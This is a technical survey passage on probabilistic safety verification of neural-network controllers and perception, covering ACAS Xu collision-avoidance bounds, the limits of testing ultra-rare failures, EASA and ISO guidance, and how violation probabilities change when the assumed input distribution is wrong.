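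They then replace the camera and the network with these error frequencies and add simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, heading straight, continues straight with probability 61%, veers right with probability 27% and veers left with probability 12%. The network reads the position correctly with probability 84% on the first image but only 74% on the second, because its errors have moved the aircraft to places where the network performs worse. After three moves, the aircraft has left the taxiway with probability 0.9% and exceeded the permitted heading of 35 degrees with probability 1.7%. These are not estimates for a real airport, because the model has so few positions and headings that a single wrong turn moves the aircraft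 a long way.

The chain draws an independent error at every step, whereas low sun would probably cause the same error in many frames. This matters for a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues add, which rejects images the network is likely to misread. The safeguard rejects 18% of all images, and in the published code the aircraft stops after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, that would happen about 3 times in 100 million, but in fog it could happen immediately. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces the problem by using a separate table of errors for each environmental condition.

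Errors that never occurred in the data are another weak point. In 2,101 images with the aircraft pointing left, the network never classified it as pointing right. By the 3/n rule, this error could still happen up to 0.14% of the time. When the aircraft is left of the centreline and already pointing left, an error rate that high would raise the chance of a forbidden further left turn from 0.004% to about 0.09%. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the whole chain but leave out transitions they did not observe.

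They also assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that their images represent it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown distribution and adds a separate step that checks the guarantee against data from deployment.

### A random model of aircraft encounters

A closed-loop model can also make the motion random instead of the perception. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach to aircraft collision avoidance. It analyses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb, to descend or to do neither. The inputs are the two aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds and the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

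In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up at an eighth of gravity, down at the same rate, or not at all, with equal probability each second. The pilot reacts to each advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

Katz and colleagues divide the inputs into cells and use an ordinary verifier to list the advisories that the network could give in each. A cell has probability 1 if it represents a near-collision, with less than 100 feet of vertical separation at time zero. For any other cell c, they compute

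P(c) = max over a of Σ p_i × (largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach)

where a is any advisory possible in c and p_i is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations. Assuming the worst advisory and the worst next cell makes every P(c) an upper bound.

The probability of a near-collision from 40 seconds away is below 6.05% for every starting state, and below 4.73% if both aircraft are in level flight. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. Because the 6.05% bound covers every starting state, it holds for every distribution over starting states, and using it doesn't require defending a particular distribution.

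The accelerations do need a defence. Giving three of them equal probability is another use of the principle of indifference, and drawing them independently each second makes steady manoeuvres very rare. An aircraft in level flight that accelerates upwards at an eighth of gravity for ten seconds is then climbing at about 2,400 feet per minute, which is unremarkable for an airliner. In the model, ten such accelerations in a row have a probability of 1 in 59,049. Katz and colleagues call their model conservative and plan to try others.

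*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) avoids probabilities by allowing any acceleration within fixed bounds. Relaxing these bounds can lead to potentially unsafe encounters, and without probabilities there is no way to show that such an encounter is unlikely.

### Failure rates too low to test

Critical systems need failure probabilities far below 6%. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider maximum failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹ takes three billion missions without a failure. At one hour each, that is about 340,000 years of testing, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

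Butler and Finelli also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these too require an impractical amount of testing. The other is to run several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail independently once in 100,000 missions, they fail together once in ten billion. But showing that they fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as before.

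Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that what prompted the paper was a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems. The limit is easy to see in Bayesian terms. Suppose that we initially consider all failure rates equally plausible and then observe t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without a failure is

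t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of running another 1,000 hours without failure is one half. Claiming a higher probability requires stronger prior beliefs about reliability, which need their own supporting evidence.

### The tail of the input distribution

A proof about the network does not remove this limit, because the limit also applies to the input distribution. Suppose a verifier proves that a collision-avoidance network fails exactly when two other aircraft approach at once. The violation probability then equals the probability of such an encounter, which has to be estimated from data. Showing that this probability is at most one in a billion would again take three billion independent records.

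Fitting a curve to the records hides the problem without solving it. Suppose a sensor reading is normally distributed, except that one reading in 100,000 is a fault far above the usual range. A set of 10,000 readings has about a 90% chance of containing no faults. A normal curve fitted to those readings would then give a probability of about one in a billion for values more than six standard deviations above the mean. That is 10,000 times too low, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

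The probability of the tail doesn't matter where a verifier has proved that there are no violations. Physical limits, such as an aircraft's top speed, can also exclude part of the tail. Otherwise, estimating the tail's probability requires either a very large number of records or an assumption about the tail's shape.

### What EASA and ISO ask for

Regulators approach the same question through operating conditions. In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires an applicant to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning part. The operational design domain guides the collection of training data and the monitoring of inputs in service. EASA treats a correct and complete definition as a precondition for good data.

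An operational design domain lists the conditions under which the system must work, so it resembles the box in a verification problem. By itself, it doesn't include how often each condition occurs, so that information has to come from the data, which EASA wants to be representative. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA doesn't specify which tools and processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

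The 2024 issue also initially excludes supervised learning in aircraft at design assurance levels A and B, the two highest, because experience is limited and EASA has no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the harder objectives. Level A covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic, for which the usual target failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's slides on the proposal include a check for biases in the data, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they do in any control loop. A proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, open for comment until August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities,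 EASA suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how they will detect drift in the data after deployment.

For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which applies to safety-related AI in series-production vehicles and has a clause on data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes growing recognition that training data must be diverse and representative, with variety in lighting, weather and road types.

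Training a network and estimating its error rate in use are conflicting aims if one dataset has to serve both. A diverse training set might contain 1,000 images from each of ten weather conditions, so that the network learns all of them. If snow makes up 1% of driving, it is ten times too common in the data, and the unweighted error rate on those images is not the error rate on the road. Weighting each condition's error rate by its share of driving corrects this, as in an operational profile, but the shares have to come from another source, such as weather records and the logs of cars already in use.

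## How far the answer moves when the distribution is wrong

Even a well-justified input distribution will be slightly wrong. The effect on the violation probability depends on the kind of error and on how large the probability is. A small error hardly changes a probability of 30%, but it can make a probability of one in a million wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### Total variation and density ratios

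Let P be the assumed input distribution, Q the true one and V the set of violating inputs. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs:

d = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

V is one of these sets, so the true violation probability is within d of the computed one. If d is 1%, a certified probability of one in a million shows only that the true one is at most 1.0001%. Nearly all of that bound comes from d, so a tighter proof about the network would barely lower it.

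Suppose Q matches P except that a fraction d of inputs come from a situation that P leaves out. Showing that d is tiny takes as much data as measuring a rare failure directly. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a d of one in a million takes three million records.

A limit on the density ratio gives a more useful bound. If the true density q is nowhere more than K times the assumed density p, then

Q(V) = ∫_V q(x) dx ≤ K ∫_V p(x) dx = K × P(V)

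The possible error now shrinks along with the violation probability. In the ACAS Xu box for property 2, for example, sampling the other aircraft's position uniformly, rather than its distance, raises the density by at most about 4%, so the violation probability can rise by at most about 4% of its value.

If the inputs are independent, the overall K is the product of the K values for each input. If each input can be up to twice as likely as assumed in some part of its range, K is 32 for five inputs and about 10^236 for 784 pixels. K is infinite if the true distribution has a heavier tail than the assumed one, and even if both are normal with the same variance but different means.

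### A shifted mean

Suppose the inputs are independent and normal, each with standard deviation σ, and the true mean is a distance s from the assumed one. If the set of violating inputs has probability p under the assumed distribution, we want the largest probability it can have under the true one.

The ratio q/p grows steadily in the direction of the shift. To make Q(V) as large as possible, we put the points with the highest ratio into V until its assumed probability reaches p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma uses the same argument to find the most powerful statistical test. The resulting set is a half-space, which is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The shift moves the mean s/σ standard deviations closer to that boundary, so

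Q(V) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s/σ)

This is the randomized-smoothing formula with the sign reversed, because p is now the probability of a bad outcome.

| Assumed probability | Shift of 0.1σ | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 9.2% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 87 in a million | 0.29% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.8 in a billion | 290 in a billion | 32 in a million |

A shift of one standard deviation can thus raise the violation probability from one in a million to about 9 in 100,000. The half-space is the worst case, but other violating sets can come close. In the example network, suppose the assumed mean of both inputs is −1, the true mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The shift is 1.41 standard deviations long. The violation probability rises from 0.007% to 0.44%, and the formula's upper bound is 0.85%.

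Small errors in many inputs add up. If the mean of each of 784 independent pixels is off by 0.1σ, the combined shift has length 2.8σ, which can raise a violation probability of one in a million to 2.5%.

A moderate amount of data can reduce this kind of error. For a single normally distributed input, about 10,000 records are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.02σ with 95% confidence. That keeps the resulting error in a one-in-a-million probability to about 10%, provided the distribution is in fact normal.

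### The shape of the tail

The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential curves placed back to back. If it has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability of a value above t is

½ exp(−√2 t/σ)

A normal variable exceeds 4.75σ with probability one in a million, whereas a Laplace variable with the same variance does so with probability 600 in a million.

This difference matters most when a violation depends on only a few inputs. If the violation depends on an equally weighted sum of 784 independent Laplace inputs, the sum is close to normal and the probability is only about 7% higher than with normal inputs. Inputs with a common cause, such as glare across a whole image, don't average out this way.

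If we know only a variable's mean and variance, we can bound the probability that it lies t standard deviations or more above its mean by 1/(1 + t²), using the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. At 4.75 standard deviations, the bound is 4.2%. Guaranteeing a probability of at most one in a million for every distribution with that mean and variance would require a boundary 1,000 standard deviations above the mean.

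*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends the semidefinite programs of Fazlyab and colleagues to all distributions with a given mean and covariance. The method limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ε of inputs. If a positive loss means a violation and the CVaR is at most zero for every distribution in the set, none of them has a violation probability above ε. For an ellipsoid of fixed shape, the safe set is the same as the one from Chebyshev's inequality, so the guarantee is no tighter, but the method also accepts other shapes, such as polytopes.

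Kishida also tested a small digit classifier on artificial inputs from six distributions, all with the mean and covariance of real images of the digit 6. The network classified every input from the uniform and normal distributions correctly, but misclassified 2.7% from a power law and 5.7% from Student's t, which has heavy tails.

### Probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures

Engineers often know more than two moments but less than a full distribution. They may know, for instance, that a sensor's error is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 1. A probability box, or p-box, represents this knowledge with two cumulative distribution functions and includes every distribution that lies between them. In this example, the probability that the error is at most x lies between Φ(x − 1) and Φ(x).

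Suppose the example network's inputs are independent, with standard deviation 0.5 and means anywhere from −1 to −0.5. The output never falls when an input rises, so the violation probability reaches its extremes, 0.007% and 0.44%, when the means are at the ends of their range. In most networks, the output rises with an input in some places and falls in others, so a verifier has to track the p-box through the layers.

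An interval Dempster-Shafer structure provides the finite description a computer needs. Like the interval belief structures mentioned earlier, it assigns probabilities to whole intervals, which may overlap, but each probability is a single number. The probability of any set is at least the total probability assigned to the intervals inside it and at most the total assigned to the intervals that intersect it.

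The branch-and-bound example with nine boxes already worked this way. Its bounds of 0.292 and 0.409 used only the probabilities of three ranges for each input, so they hold for any independent inputs with those probabilities, whatever the tail beyond 1 looks like.

The answer also depends heavily on whether the inputs are independent. If each input of the example network is standard normal but their dependence is unknown, the violation probability can be anywhere from 15.9% to 61.7%. It is lowest when the two inputs always exceed 1 together and each is negative whenever the other lies between 0 and 1.

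### The zonotopic method

Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, turn these structures into guaranteed bounds for ReLU networks. Their method has four steps:

1. Enclose the p-box of each input in an interval Dempster-Shafer structure.
2. Form a box from every combination of one interval per input. The method assumes independent inputs, so the probability of a box is the product of the interval probabilities.
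3. Pass each box through the network as a zonotope, a set of points c + ε1g1 + … + εmgm in which each coefficient ε ranges from −1 to 1. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. Each undecided ReLU adds a new coefficient and encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines.
4. Add up the probabilities of the zonotopes that certainly violate the property to get the lower bound, and of all those that might violate it to get the upper bound.

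Zonotopes help because they track how values depend on each other. Goubault and Putot illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2), where x1 is uniform between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The output is at least 2 with probability exactly 25%. With 1,000 intervals per input, propagating intervals alone bounded this probability between 6.2% and 50.2%, while zonotopes bounded it between 25.0% and 25.1%. Both calculations took about three seconds.

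For property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks, the five inputs were divided into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 boxes. The table compares some of the results with those from ProbStar's approximate mode.

| Network | Zonotopic bounds | Seconds | ProbStar bounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 2.0% | 46 | 0.0003% to 5.3% | 207 |
| 2-9 | 0 to 7.7% | 51 | 0.03% to 10.7% | 505 |
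| 3-1 | 1.7% to 8.8% | 44 | 3.1% to 7.3% | 203 |
| 3-7 | 0.006% to 13.6% | 44 | 0.2% to 7.5% | 331 |
| 4-7 | 1.3% to 10.6% | 44 | 2.1% to 10.8% | 419 |

The zonotopic method was 3.5 to 10 times faster than ProbStar on all nine networks tested, even though it ran on a slightly slower computer. ProbStar's intervals were narrower on six of the nine, but they rely on numerical estimates of Gaussian probabilities, so they are not guaranteed as the zonotopic bounds are. The later regression-tree method of Li and colleagues gave narrower intervals on all nine, though it took up to 386 seconds and used a GPU.

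Goubault and Putot chose the number of intervals by hand. They also tried a simple automatic procedure, which took 112 seconds on network 1-6 and gave an upper bound of 2.8%.

Tran and colleagues, who developed ProbStar, acknowledge that the zonotopic method handles much more general input uncertainty. But the ACAS Xu comparison used normal distributions with exactly known means and variances, so that both methods solved the same problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show how wide the bounds become when the means and variances are uncertain, and that uncertainty is the main reason to use p-boxes.

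### Later work on imprecise probabilities

Part of the width of the zonotopic bounds comes from how the method encloses undecided units. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) instead samples distributions from the p-box and propagates them. The paper proves error bounds for samples that cover the p-box densely enough. On ACAS Xu, it also uses the samples to estimate how much of the zonotopic bounds' width is unnecessary.

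To avoid assuming that the inputs are independent, *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, joins them with a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other separately from their individual distributions. On the small network above, this narrowed the interval-only bounds from 6.2–50.2% to 24.8–25.2%, in about twice the time zonotopes needed. The paper also applies the method to sigmoid networks with up to eight layers that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System, using both exact uniform and imprecise normal inputs. The bounds still loosen with depth, and ReLU units require an especially cautious approximation.

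That method requires a known copula. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* allows a range of copulas as well, so its bounds would hold for every compatible combination of input distributions and dependence. However, the number of intervals grows exponentially. With five inputs and ten intervals each, a first-layer unit has 100,000 intervals. If the first layer has 50 units, as in ACAS Xu, a second-layer unit would have 10^250 intervals unless the program merged some of them. Better merging rules to keep the computation manageable remain future work.

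### Certificates for every nearby distribution

Another way to define a set of distributions is to choose a reference distribution and include everything within some distance of it. One common choice is the Hellinger distance H, where

H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

The Hellinger distance H between the assumed input distribution P and the true distribution Q ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same input. Let V be the set of inputs that violate the property. If P(V) = sin²(a), then Q(V) can be at most sin²(a + arccos(1 − H²)), as long as the combined angle stays below 90 degrees. With H = 0.1, a probability of 5% can rise to 12.9%, and one in a million can rise to 2.0%. A certificate based on this bound can therefore be informative about ordinary error rates, but it provides almost no information about very rare failures.

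Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, apply the Hellinger distance to fairness, where the relevant probabilities are usually large. They bound a classifier's average loss, such as its error rate, on every fair distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. They call a distribution fair if the true outcome is equally common in every group, for example if the same share of women and men earn more than $50,000.

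The method divides people by group and true outcome. In the simpler version, only the sizes of these subpopulations can change. Finding the worst case is a small convex optimization problem that uses each subpopulation's share and average loss, and the bound is exact. In the general version, the distribution within each subpopulation can change too, which makes the bound looser. Both versions treat the network as a black box, so its size doesn't affect the optimization.

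Kang and colleagues compared their bounds with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated fair distributions, using six datasets. When only the sizes changed, the worst losses were usually close to the bound. But if the training data are very unequal, there may be no fair distribution within the chosen distance, and then the method gives no certificate. The bound applies to a hypothetical fair population, so it doesn't show whether a hiring program meets the 80% rule for its real applicants.

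Total variation and Hellinger distance are poorly suited to small changes that affect every input. If every camera image is slightly brighter than assumed, the two distributions may have almost no images in common, and both distances are then close to 1. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far, on average, we have to move inputs to turn one distribution into the other. Call this average β, and let V_r be the set of inputs within a distance r of a violation. An input that ends up in V either started in V_r or moved farther than r. By Markov's inequality, the second case has probability at most β/r, so

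Q(V) ≤ P(V_r) + β/r

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) gives a guarantee with a similar structure for the states a system can reach. The guarantee's extra term depends on the ratio between the Wasserstein distance and the size of the deviations the analysis already allows.

The β/r term makes this approach impractical for very small probabilities. If position measurements are off by 1 centimetre on average, keeping the term at 1% requires a safety margin of 1 metre, and keeping it at one in a million requires 10 kilometres. The term disappears if we can limit how far every input moves, rather than only the average distance.

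*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) draws samples only from the reference distribution but makes the failure threshold stricter by the radius of the set times a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the safety margin can change. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a Lipschitz condition to bound the average loss after a Wasserstein shift. That condition excludes a loss that counts violations, because such a loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

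### Worst case, one distribution or a set

Worst-case verification and verification under a single input distribution are two extremes of the same approach. The worst case covers every distribution on the box. If any input violates the property, one of these distributions puts all its probability on that input, so the maximum violation probability is 100%. ACAS Xu network 4-9 with property 2 illustrates the drawbacks of both extremes.

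| Distributions covered | Upper bound on the violation probability | Computation | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distributions on the box | 100% | Usually the least, since one violation settles it | That inputs stay in the box |
| Uniform only | 0.29% | One hour with PV | The whole distribution, including how inputs depend on each other |
| Density at most 10 times uniform | 2.9% | No more than for uniform | That no part of the box is over 10 times as common as assumed |

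The last row multiplies PV's upper bound by K = 10. That row's condition is weaker than uniformity but could still fail, because aircraft often fly at a few standard speeds, where the true density may have sharp peaks.

Worst-case verification is the best choice when it proves the property or when an attacker can choose the inputs. Otherwise, its upper bound on the probability of a violation is 100%, which gives no information about how rare violations are.

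Using a single input distribution gives the tightest answer and is reasonable when a known physical process produces the inputs, as with some sensor noise. Otherwise, the answer depends entirely on evidence for that distribution, which is hardest to obtain in the tail. For fairness verification, using a single distribution is risky even without rare events, because some verdicts have changed with the population model.

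Using a set of distributions instead of a single one is usually worth the loss of precision when the violation probability is a few per cent. For very small probabilities, most of the sets above are too large to be useful, unless a verifier has already proved that the property holds in the tail or there is good evidence for a limit on the density ratio.

PV's verdict on each box doesn't depend on the input distribution, so an engineer who saves the boxes can recompute the bounds for another distribution by adding up the boxes' new probabilities, without repeating the analysis. If the undecided boxes become much more probable, PV can continue splitting them.

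The size of the set must also be justified, because a developer could choose one just small enough for the network to pass. Reporting how wrong the distribution can be without changing the verdict is more informative. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and the computed probability is one in a million under independent normal noise. The network still meets the limit if the mean shifts by up to 1.03 standard deviations in any direction, and a reviewer can compare that figure with records from the sensor.
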